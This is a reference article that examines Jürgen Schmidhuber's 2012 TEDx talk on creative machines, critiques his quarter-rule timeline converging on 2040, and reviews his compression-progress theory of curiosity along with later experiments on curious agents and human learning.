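# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2012 TEDx talk "When creative machines overtake man"

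## The talk and its argument

*When creative machines overtake man* is a short talk about the future of artificial intelligence that the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave on 20 January 2012 at TEDxLausanne in Switzerland. TEDx events are local, volunteer-run conferences in the style of TED, an American organisation known for short public lectures. Schmidhuber said that the great events of human history come ever faster and will converge around 2040, that an algorithm can capture curiosity and creativity, and that machines smarter than humans will arrive within decades and spread into space.

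The recording lasts 12 minutes and 47 seconds and went online on 10 March 2012, according to *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber's web page on the theory behind the talk. Quotations from the talk follow the full transcript on the Kurzweil Library website, dated 31 March 2012.

### The speaker

Schmidhuber had turned 49 three days before the talk. He had been a director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory in Lugano, since 1995, and a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Lugano since 2009. His speaker profile on the lecture site VideoLectures, *Jurgen Schmidhuber*, opens with his ambition to build an optimal scientist and then retire. He has since moved to the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he is a professor of computer science and co-chairs a centre for generative AI, according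 to KAUST's staff page *Jürgen Schmidhuber*.

Other researchers knew him mainly for his work on recurrent neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths start out random, and a learning algorithm uses a large set of examples to adjust them little by little, bringing the network's outputs closer to the right ones. In a recurrent network, some connections loop back, so earlier inputs can affect what the network does now. Speech and handwriting require this because the meaning of a sound or a pen stroke depends on what came before it.

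Early recurrent networks worked badly over long stretches of time because the correction signal that the learning algorithm passes back through earlier steps tended to grow uncontrollably or vanish. In 1997, Schmidhuber and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published a design that overcame this problem, called long short-term memory (LSTM). Schmidhuber's 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes a test with strings of a's followed by the same number of b's and then the same number of c's. An LSTM network trained only on strings with up to ten of each letter could handle strings with a thousand of each, so it had learned the rule and not just memorised examples. Results like this contributed a good deal to his optimism in Lausanne.

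### The argument in the order he gave it

Schmidhuber began by saying that as a boy he wanted to be a physicist like Einstein. As a teenager, he realised that he could have a much bigger impact by instead building a scientist smarter than himself and "letting him do the remaining work." The machine he has in mind is therefore a researcher, which is why so much of the talk is about creativity.

He then said that the most important events in the 40,000 years since modern humans came out of Africa have followed one another at ever shorter intervals. His quarter rule for finding them divides the time from one event to about 2040 by four, which gives the time from the next event to 2040. Dividing again gives the event after that. The series runs from the first villages to the World Wide Web, and because the intervals shrink towards zero, the events converge on a single date, which Schmidhuber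 calls Omega.

He added that some people call it "the Singularity". The technological singularity is the idea that technical progress will become so fast that humans can no longer foresee or control what comes next, usually because machines have begun to design better machines. In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber linked his version to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who spoke of an approaching singularity in history, and to the writer Vernor Vinge's closely related technological singularity.

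He gave two reasons for preferring Omega. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, had used the word about a century earlier (the 2006 paper dates the term "Omega point" to 1916), and it "sounds so much like 'Oh my God.'" For Teilhard, the Omega point was the state of maximum complexity and consciousness towards which the universe must evolve, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Omega Point*, and he identified that state with Christ. Schmidhuber kept the name and the idea of convergence, but left out the theology and added a date.

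Schmidhuber then turned from history to hardware. He said computers would soon be faster than human brains, because a Swiss franc bought 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power with each passing decade.

Schmidhuber anticipated the objection that a fast computer still lacks the general problem-solving software of humans. "But that's too pessimistic," he replied, saying that in theory such software already exists. He was referring to what his lab calls universal problem solvers, mathematically defined agents that are optimal for a very wide class of problems. One of them is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed with funding from a grant of Schmidhuber's. At each step, AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many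 such explanations. Another is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code as soon as it has found a proof that the rewrite will serve its goal. In 2006 he wrote that practical implementations of it did not yet exist.

So he also pointed to neural networks, which he called "not quite as universal, but very practical". Networks from his lab were winning international competitions in reading handwriting and had just won one in recognising traffic signs, where humans came second.

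The other objection he anticipated was that computers will never be creative. He called this too pessimistic as well, and answered it with a theory that draws on data compression and reinforcement learning. Compressing data means storing it in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. For example, a short instruction can replace a million repetitions of the same letter. Prediction also saves space, because a program does not have to store what it can predict. Schmidhuber gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that greatly reduces the number of bits needed to record falling apples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. No teacher supplies the right action, and the program's only feedback is the reward, which is a number.

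Schmidhuber's curious machine has two parts, a compressor and a controller. The compressor encodes everything the machine has observed in as few bits as it can. When it discovers a new regularity, the code becomes shorter, and he calls the size of this improvement "the wow-effect or fun". The controller chooses the machine's actions and receives the improvement as its reward. It therefore learns to create experiences that the compressor can still learn from, much as a physicist designs an experiment in the hope of finding an unpublished law. On this view, art, music and humour come from the same drive.

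After answering those objections, Schmidhuber concluded that his daughters, who were born around 2000 and can expect to see 2100, will spend much of their lives in a world where the smartest things are "the artificial brains of an emerging robot civilization". He expected that civilisation to spread through the solar system and beyond, because space is hostile to humans but "nice to robots". He complained that hardly any politician had noticed, and compared the situation to water lilies that double their share of a pond every day and attract attention only a few days before they fill it.

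He closed by advising people to stop thinking in terms of humans against robots and to see humankind as "a stepping stone (not the last one)" on the universe's path towards greater complexity. Schmidhuber is closer to Teilhard here than he is with the date.

### Which claims carry the forecast

The forecast of a robot civilisation seems to depend on all three claims, about hardware, learning software and creativity. Without general software, a computer faster than a brain can only calculate quickly. A program that learns whatever people set it to learn could still leave the choice of problems to humans. The theory of creativity is meant to fill that gap, because a machine rewarded for its own learning invents its own tasks. The theory also makes the move into space more plausible, since curious machines might go there for their own reasons and not only on human orders.

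The forecast does not depend on the timeline. Even if great events only seem to cluster near the present because people remember recent ones better, computers would keep getting cheaper and neural networks would keep improving. Schmidhuber had raised this doubt about the timeline in print in 2006, but he left it out of the talk. A sound timeline would also establish little about AI, because it would show only that something momentous is due between now and 2040. One would still need the claims about computers to identify what that is.

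Without the timeline, the forecast would lose its date, because the year 2040 comes from the quarter rule and the historical pattern behind it. Schmidhuber is vaguer when he speaks of machines alone. He predicts that creative machines will have more computing power than the brain "in a few decades", and that smarter-than-human machines will exist for a substantial part of the lives of his daughters, who may live until 2100. If machines overtook humans in 2060, that would be twenty years after Omega but would still fit what he said about his daughters.

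The weakest point is probably the step about software. The forecast needs a single system that is both universal and practical, but the universal problem solvers were impractical, and the networks that worked in practice were not universal. Apart from promising more computing power, Schmidhuber did not explain in the talk how to build such a system. He conceded that creative machines so far amounted to "little case studies". His replies on software and creativity, if they succeed, show that a common reason for thinking machines cannot overtake humans is a bad one. That is worth showing, but a prediction with a timescale of "decades" also needs a reason to expect machines to overtake humans in that time.

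Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, made a similar complaint that year. He was replying to Schmidhuber (2012), an updated version of Schmidhuber's history paper that contains most of the talk's material and includes Sloman's reply as an appendix. Sloman accepted that the networks beat their rivals on benchmark tests, but he doubted that the tests had much to do with animal or human intelligence. He saw no reason to believe that such work would help to close the enormous gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. Handwriting recognition did not impress him, because a network trained for it only reproduces the labels that people have given. He wrote that he would be impressed by a robot that could look at a picture of a toy crane and build it from Meccano parts, or by a program whose mathematics or music matched that of an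 outstanding school pupil. His objection does not refute the forecast, which concerned machines that did not yet exist, but it shows that the contest results Schmidhuber relied on in 2012 were weak evidence of general ability.

Schmidhuber's closing advice to be "content with that little role" assumes both that machines will become smarter than people and that growing complexity in the universe is good, or at least a fair exchange for human pre-eminence. He offers no argument for the second assumption, and someone who rejects it could accept the forecast and be alarmed by it.

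### Jokes and hedges

The talk is funny, and some of the jokes also illustrate its argument. After listing handwriting contests in French, Arabic and Chinese, Schmidhuber remarked that nobody in his team spoke a word of Arabic or Chinese, and added, "And our French is also not so good." His team did not have to know the languages, because the networks extracted the regularities from millions of examples.

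Schmidhuber used another joke to demonstrate his theory. He said he once gave a talk to an audience of one, a young woman, and told her he would be speaking just for her. She asked him to hurry because she had to clean the room. He then said his theory explains why some listeners find this funny. In his terms, the punch line breaks the expectation that she came for the lecture, and the fun is in quickly learning a new pattern that fits the whole story, including the empty hall. The joke is weak evidence for the theory, since older theories of humour that rely on surprise alone would also predict a laugh, but it conveys the idea to a lay audience faster than a definition would.

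Schmidhuber also joked that many have learned the hard way that the future is difficult to predict, "including myself and the guy responsible for my investments." He made the remark on reaching about 2030, the first date in his timeline that still lay ahead, and did not say what would happen then. He was more confident about other predictions. He went on to say that one can "confidently" predict the growth of computing power, and he claimed without qualification that his daughters will live among smarter machines. He said that robots will "presumably" spread beyond the solar system.

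### Before and after Lausanne

Little in the talk was new. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), his contribution to an AI summit in Ascona, had already combined hardware growth, universal problem solvers and the theory of creativity. Between 2007 and 2011 he lectured on that theory in places including Singapore, New York and Oxford. In 2017 he gave a second, slightly longer TEDx talk at Lake Como, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*, and again forecast machines much smarter than humans that would set their own goals and leave for space. He made this forecast without mentioning Omega. He also retold the story of the one-woman audience, but in this version she was the next speaker.

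## The timeline that converges around 2040

Schmidhuber's timeline begins 40,000 years before Omega, and the quarter rule generates the rest. As a formula:

years before Omega = 40,000 / 4^n

Here n counts the steps, starting from 0. With Omega at 2040, Schmidhuber's entries in the talk fall on these dates:

| n | Years before Omega | Date | What he places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | about 38,000 BC | Modern humans emerge from Africa |
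| 1 | 10,000 | about 8000 BC | Agriculture, domestic animals, first villages |
| 2 | 2,500 | about 460 BC | Axial Age, ancient Greece |
| 3 | 625 | about 1415 | Renaissance, printing press, age of exploration |
| 4 | 156 | about 1884 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, population explosion |
| 5 | 39 | about 2001 | World Wide Web, cheap computers, mobile phones |
| 6 | 10 | about 2030 | Left open |

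The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BC, when new religions and philosophies arose separately in China, India and the Mediterranean.

Infinitely many steps fit before 2040 because each takes three quarters of the remaining time. The gaps between events are 30,000, 7,500, 1,875 years and so on, an infinite series that sums to exactly 40,000 years. After 2030, the next events would fall in 2037 and 2039, and the twentieth step would come about one second before Omega. Nothing comparable to the Renaissance can happen in a second, so the pattern has to break down before Omega even if it has held until now. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, accepts that time will not stop at Omega and suggests that perhaps only human-dominated history will end.

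### Checking the dates

In the talk, Schmidhuber said that agriculture, the Axial Age and the Renaissance fall "precisely" where the rule puts them. But an earlier version of the list, in his 2006 paper, gives each date an error bar of not much more than 10 percent.

Agriculture and the Axial Age meet that standard reasonably well. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) reprints two lists of milestones that the physicists Theodore Modis and Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of each other. Modis dates agriculture to 11,000 years ago, and Panov to between 9,000 and 12,000 years ago. Modis dates the Axial Age to about 440 BC, and Panov to 800 to 500 BC.

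Other entries fit badly. Researchers usually date the main migration of modern humans out of Africa to between 50,000 and 70,000 years ago, and by 40,000 years ago people had already reached Australia. In the entry for 1884, Schmidhuber called the start of the population explosion "from 1 billion to soon 10 billion" the biggest event of them all. But the world's population reached its first billion around 1804, 236 years before Omega rather than 156. The web can be dated to 1990, when Tim Berners-Lee created it, or to the following decade, when the general public took it up.

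The entries are also broad. The 1884 entry covers at least seven developments, including Einstein's birth, so if one doesn't fit the date, another can be used instead.

### How the timeline changed

The timeline began as a history of computing. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) argued that each major breakthrough in the field had taken about half as long to arrive as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later. A century after Babbage, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing, and the web followed after another half century. On this pattern, the next breakthrough was due in 2015. The intervals after 1990, of 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, add up to 50 years, which gives 2040. Schmidhuber therefore had the date of Omega before he extended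 the pattern to the rest of human history. He called the extrapolation a naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking.

In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the timeline, now halving the time to Omega at each step and measuring it in human lifetimes of 80 years, starting 2^9 lifetimes (about 41,000 years) before Omega. The talk quarters the time at each step, so it keeps only every second entry. It omits the first high civilisations and writing, at 5,120 years before Omega, and the Enlightenment and the steam engine, at 320 years. Leaving writing out of a list of history's most important events is strange, because in 2006 he had called it "the most important invention of recorded history".

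The talk also omits the halving list's next prediction, for 2020. A sympathetic reader could now match large language models to that date and deep learning to 2015. Both choices are defensible, but they are made in hindsight.

Schmidhuber also changed which events he listed for a given date. For half a lifetime before Omega, the 2006 paper lists personal computers and the web, while his contribution to the Ascona summit lists the dismantling of most of the world's most destructive weapons after the Cold War.

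In 2014 he found what he calls a "beautiful pattern" that starts with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. Schmidhuber still divides by four and still puts Omega at 2040 or so. The early steps give the origin of life (3.5 billion years ago), mobile animal-like life (900 million), the first mammals (220 million), primates (55 million) and hominids (13 million). Then come stone tools (3.5 million), controlled fire (800,000) and anatomically modern humans (200,000). From there the series covers the same ground as the talk:

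| Talk, 2012: years before Omega | Event | Big Bang series, 2014: years before Omega | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Modern humans emerge from Africa | 50,000 | Behaviourally modern humans start colonising the world |
| 10,000 | Agriculture | 13,000 | Agriculture |
| 2,500 | Axial Age | 3,300 | Iron Age population explosion |
| 625 | Renaissance, printing | 800 | Guns and rockets in China |
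| 156 | Combustion engines, electricity | 200 | Industrial revolution, telephone |
| 39 | Web and mobile phones spread | 50 | End of the Cold War, web created |
| 10 | Left open | 13 | Cheap AI with the power of a human brain |

The dates in the 2014 series lie about 30 percent further back than those in the talk, so error bars of 10 percent around the two sets do not overlap, and an event that fits one series well cannot fit the other. Schmidhuber presented both as good fits, partly by choosing different events and partly by giving the same events different dates. He places agriculture at 10,000 years in one series and 13,000 in the other, and dates the web from its spread in one and its creation in the other. He also dates guns to about 1400 in the 2006 list but to the 13th century in the Big Bang series.

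Schmidhuber acknowledges that he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, "but only quarters seem to work." This weakens his case, because someone who tries several rules and reports the best one will find a better fit than chance would suggest.

The last step of the 2014 series falls 12.9 years before Omega, in early 2027. Schmidhuber put it at more or less 2030 in the 2022 text and at 2029 in the December 2025 revision. If the interval is right, those dates imply an Omega in 2042 or 2043, which "2040 or so" perhaps allows. The revision also adds a shorter version with steps of about a factor of 1,000: the Big Bang 13 billion years ago, hominids 13 million, civilisation 13 thousand, and soon a revolutionary period of 13 years. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves only two events to check between the Big Bang and the present. Modis's date for hominids is 28.5 million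 years ago, more than twice Schmidhuber's figure.

### How easily such a list fits

The calculations in this section are this reference's own. Suppose that an event falls at random in logarithmic time, so that it is as likely to land between 40,000 and 10,000 years before Omega as between 10,000 and 2,500. A band of 10 percent on either side of a predicted date covers ln(1.1/0.9) / ln 4 of one such interval, so a single random event has about a 14 percent chance of landing in the band. If each interval contained only one great event, all six would land in their bands about once in 110,000 tries, and the talk's list would be very surprising.

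But history has many candidate events. With 20 candidates per interval, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.855^20, or about 96 percent, and the chance that all six intervals contain a hit is 0.956^6, or about 76 percent. The chance of hitting all six drops to 24 percent with ten candidates per interval and rises to 95 percent with thirty. Twenty seems a modest number for someone free to choose among inventions, religions, wars, empires and scientific discoveries anywhere in the world. The real odds are slightly better, because the first event sets the scale and so cannot miss.

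The rule takes the date of Omega as given, but one can also try to estimate that date from the events. The old ones hardly help, since moving Omega by fifty years changes a distance of 10,000 years by half a percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on the two most recent events. If these fell in 1884 and 2000, the rule puts Omega at 2039. Dating the web to its creation in 1990 instead of 2000 moves Omega to 2025. Keeping the web at 2000 but dating the population explosion to the first billion in 1804 moves it to 2065. The choice of 2040 owes more to the older computing series than to the Axial Age or the Renaissance.

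This does not rule out real acceleration. The calculation places candidate events at random in logarithmic time, which assumes that they become more frequent towards the present, and it leaves that crowding unexplained. It undermines only the extra evidence that people see in the close match with quarters.

### Schmidhuber's own doubts

At the end of the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber himself tells readers to take the list with a grain of salt. He admits that he is very interested in witnessing Omega and notes that, since he was born in 1963, he perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040. This may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and overlook others.

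Schmidhuber then imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that printing came to the West around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. The historian expects the next intervals to be 12 years, 6 years and so on, so that history converges around 1540. This argument has the same form as Schmidhuber's own computing series of 2003, and readers know that history did not converge around 1540. Schmidhuber adds that many of the other events such a historian would have found important are mostly forgotten today.

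His explanation is that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space in the history books as the period between four and eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. If only a few events from each period are remembered, they will seem to come faster and faster towards the present, whatever the real pace of history. Schmidhuber suggests that this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

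This is probably the best objection to the timeline, and he never answered it. He still asks whether the pattern is just a by-product of memory at the end of the abstract of Schmidhuber (2012), from the same year as the talk. A defender could correctly reply that some quantities that do not depend on memory, such as population or computing power, have also accelerated, but these do not single out 1415 or 1884, and they need not converge in 2040.

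### Other lists of milestones

The best-known chart of accelerating milestones is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The chart plots the time between successive milestones, and Kurzweil concludes that a singularity will come in 2045. In 2006 Schmidhuber objected that the historians behind Kurzweil's chart were all contemporaries and so presumably shared a bias.

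Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, had more specific complaints. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he had gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He sorted the dates into logarithmic time intervals, chosen so that each contained one cluster, and made each cluster a milestone. This probably helped produce the chart's smooth logarithmic spacing.

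In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) adds that two of the lists were not independent of the others. One came to him without dates, so he supplied them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil nevertheless counted the average of thirteen lists as a further list and claimed fifteen independent sources. Modis had included his own list partly because the others neglected the 20th century. This matters because the most recent events largely decide where such a series converges.

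Modis accepts that change has accelerated, but he expects it to slow down. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In a 2002 article, he found that an S-curve whose rate of change peaked around 1990 fitted the data slightly better than an exponential curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), a chapter in the same book as Schmidhuber's update, Modis points out that the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole 20th century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), which updates the 2002 article, he reports seeing none of the milestones that the exponential trend had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. The S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

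This is a better test than fitting the past, but Modis judged his own forecast, and someone else might well count the smartphone or deep learning. S-curves can also mislead. In the 2012 chapter, Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent within ten years and grow further only later, but it is now well over half.

Korotayev offers the most serious defence of such lists. Korotayev turned the waiting times in Modis's list into a rate of milestones per year and found that the following curve fits almost perfectly:

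milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The curve is a hyperbola, so unlike an exponential curve, it becomes infinite at a definite date. Panov's list gives nearly the same formula, with 2027 as that date. The two men used entirely different sources and agreed on the name and date of only one milestone, so Korotayev takes the similarity of the formulas as evidence of a real regularity in the growth of complexity.

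The match is striking, but memory could also explain it. If two people choose largely different events and still get the same curve, its shape must come from how densely they sample each period. Real acceleration and the memory effect would both produce that sampling pattern. The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the wait after a milestone can never be longer than the time left until the end date, so both are bound to shrink together.

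Korotayev's constant of about 2 means that roughly half of the remaining time passes before each new milestone, as in Schmidhuber's 2006 list. The quarter rule would give a constant of 4/3, so Korotayev's numbers do not support quarters in particular. The factor seems to depend on how many events the author includes.

Korotayev does not expect an explosion either. He reads the end date as a turning point after which the pace of change will gradually slow, and his main reason is what happened to world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to population figures and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026, as the Slate Star Codex blog essay *1960* recounts. The curve had fitted many centuries of growth very well. But population growth stopped following it in the mid-1960s, according to *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, an article on what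 may follow such a turning point.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would define a great event before anyone looks at the dates. Historians who do not know the rule would then list the events and estimate how uncertain each date is. One could also try factors other than one quarter, along with other starting points and end dates, and see how many fit equally well.

Old history books could help show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory, and a sample of them would be much better evidence than Schmidhuber's imaginary historian of 1525. The quarter rule puts no event of the first rank between 1415 and 1884, so a list drawn up in 1800 should show no crowding towards its end. If memory produces the pattern, historians in 1800 will have seen great events crowding into their own lifetimes, as Schmidhuber's historian did.

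The remaining test is whether the pattern can predict the next great event. With error bars of 10 percent and Omega at 2040, the 2014 series requires one between late 2025 and mid-2028, and the talk's series requires one between 2029 and 2031. Schmidhuber did not say in Lausanne what that event would be. Since 2022 he has named a candidate, cheap AI with the power of a human brain, but he attributes the prediction to "many" and has not said what would count as a failed prediction.

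## The theory of curiosity and creativity

According to Schmidhuber's theory, a machine that earns reward for its own learning will explore the world usefully, even if nobody gives it a task. He also claims that the same drive explains why people make and enjoy science, art and jokes. In Lausanne he combined the two claims, saying that the theory explains these things "to the extent that we can begin to build artificial scientists and artists." The two claims need different evidence, because a reward for learning could make robots better explorers even if people love music for other reasons.

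### The loop

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) fully describes how a curious agent works. The agent stores everything it observes and does. To show this is feasible, Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a lifetime, roughly the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

As in the talk, the compressor learns to encode this history in fewer bits, and the controller learns to act in ways that increase the number of bits saved, which Schmidhuber calls intrinsic reward.

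As a formula:

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here r_int(t+1) is the intrinsic reward at time t+1, p(t) is the compressor before its latest round of learning, and p(t+1) is the compressor afterwards. The history h contains all observations, actions and rewards up to time t+1. C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode h, including the bits that describe the compressor itself. Those bits are included because a compressor could otherwise lower C by storing the data in its own program. In another version of C, halving the computing time counts as much as saving one bit.

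The old and new compressors have to encode the same history. Suppose the old one needs 400 bits for everything up to yesterday, and today the agent sees 100 random bits. A compressor that has learned nothing now needs 500 bits. Comparing those 500 bits with yesterday's 400 would penalize the agent for observing more data. Both compressors need 500 bits for today's history, so the reward is correctly 0.

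### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber uses the formula to define beauty and interestingness. Something is beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. In the 2008 paper, he calls beauty "proportional to the number of bits", which, taken literally, would make random noise the most beautiful thing. His examples show that he means the opposite, and on his web page about the theory he defines beauty as the negative number of bits. Interestingness is then the change in beauty from one moment to the next.

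Schmidhuber uses faces as an example. An observer who has stored a typical face needs to encode only how a new face differs from it. A face close to the typical one therefore has a short description and counts as beautiful. It becomes boring once the observer has nothing left to learn from it, even if it remains beautiful.

Suppose an agent receives three streams of 1,000 bits each:

| Stream | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward | Reward when it comes again |
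|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, already learned | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden pattern | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 0 |

The constant stream is the most beautiful and the random one the least, but neither is interesting. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) illustrates these extremes with an agent that always stays in the dark and one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. An agent gets a reward only from the stream with the hidden pattern, and only once.

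Whether a stream counts as random depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random to a program that only gathers statistics, so it would earn no reward from them, but a program that could discover the short algorithm for computing π would earn a large one.

### From prediction error to compression progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, instead earned reward in proportion to the errors of a recurrent network that predicted what the agent would sense next. This assumes that a large error means there is something to learn. In the example above, the agent would keep earning reward from the random stream forever, because the stream is unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen of static.

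The 1991 version fixed this by rewarding improvement in the predictor. It added a model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise caused large errors but little lasting change in the predictor, so the model learned to forecast no change from it.

In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured learning as the distance between the agent's probabilities before and after an observation. Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti later called this quantity Bayesian surprise and found that it predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier measures.

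In the 1997 version, two modules bet against each other on the outcomes of experiments. Each could propose a small program as an experiment, and the loser of the bet paid the winner. To win, a module had to find a regularity that its opponent had not yet learned. Once the opponent learned it, the module could no longer win by betting on it.

### What the reward costs to compute

One objection is that the ideal version of the theory can't be computed. No general method finds the shortest description of a set of data, and the theoretically best controller would be a universal problem solver. Schmidhuber accepts this, but he can reply that the formula compares two compressors the agent actually has, so it doesn't need the shortest description. This answers the objection but leaves open the choice of compressor and controller, which will heavily affect how well the agent explores.

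The amount of computation is a more serious problem, because the agent has to run two compressors over its entire, growing history to calculate a single reward. Schmidhuber lets the compressor work in parallel while the controller keeps acting. The reward may then arrive long after the action that earned it, and the controller has to work out which action that was. The rewards also change, because the same experience brings less reward as the agent learns. In 2008 he listed finding an accurate measure of progress that takes little computation as a question for future research.

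How best to measure interestingness is still an open question. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that existing measures register progress only after the agent has done the learning. They propose redefining interestingness as the progress an agent can expect to make in the future. In their mathematical model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the effort made since the last one, and experiments with three simple models of computation showed the same trend.

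The forecast depends on which data the agent assumes to be likely. *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of the argument, shows that if the agent assumes that data that take long to compute are improbable, it should expect no further progress. Schmidhuber had proposed that assumption in 2002. The proofs measure effort on a scale that grows too fast for any physical computer, so they currently offer little practical guidance.

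### Curious machines

The best-known large test used the older kind of reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for errors in predicting the next screen. The agents never saw the score, but they outscored random play in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how the program simplified the screen images. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

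This probably makes curiosity look more useful than it is. Game designers put new sights where they want players to go, so novelty and score tend to rise together. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

The results were clearer in a maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only at the goal never found it, while one with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, as expected from the noisy-TV argument, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

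Recent work comes closer to rewarding progress. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built an agent on a language model and let it choose its own goals in a text-based game. Repeatedly testing the agent on every goal would be impractical, so a copy of the language model learned to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal and could apply what it learned to similar goals. The agent practised most on the goals whose estimates had recently changed most. It mastered all the goals, while the rival methods did so only if experts had grouped the goals beforehand. The researchers designed the game to test generalisation between similar goals, so it is a favourable setting for this method.

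Progress on one goal is also a poor guide to what that goal makes possible later. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) therefore combined measured progress with a language model's forecasts of later benefits. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game. Some learners improved only slightly faster, while others made larger gains that lasted to the end of training.

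Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this approach will be enough. Language models have learned what people find worth learning, which may differ from what a machine can learn from. The models may not even copy human curiosity well, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that they choose goals differently from people.

Curiosity plays a smaller role in training language models. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the models explore mainly by picking words at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and curiosity rewards are an optional addition. *Count Counts* (2025) adds one such reward for lines of reasoning the model has rarely tried, which improved results on difficult reasoning tests.

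Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on mathematics problems and gave a bonus when a model had assigned its own answer a low probability, or when several estimates of its likely reward differed. This raised scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by about 3 points. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because otherwise a model might learn to produce strange and wrong answers. Both methods reward novelty or surprise, so they are closer to Schmidhuber's 1990 version than to compression progress.

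These results support a modest form of the engineering claim. Curiosity rewards help when ordinary rewards are rare, and rewarding progress can help an agent choose what to practise. None of these experiments used Schmidhuber's full formula, which measures progress over the agent's whole history.

### Do people seek out learning?

Psychologists have taken up the idea too. According to the "learning progress" account of curiosity, people become curious where their predictions are improving. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces this account to AI and robotics.

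*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory on 382 people in an online game. The players met four families of monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In three families, the food depended on the monster's appearance, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn it. After 15 practice rounds with each family, players freely chose which family to play in each of 250 rounds. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other to play as they liked.

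They then tried to predict each person's choices from two numbers, the recent share of correct answers and the recent change in that share. A model using both numbers predicted choices better than models using only one for 71 percent of the group that expected a test and 74 percent of the other group. About 64 percent of the people whose choices mainly followed their progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who chose whatever they got wrong most often.

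This is good evidence that people keep track of their progress, but it doesn't show that most people seek it out. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation above 0.6, so many players must have tended to avoid the families where they were improving. Those who expected a test spent 37 percent of their time on the random family, more than on any other, whereas an ideal compressor would have lost interest in it.

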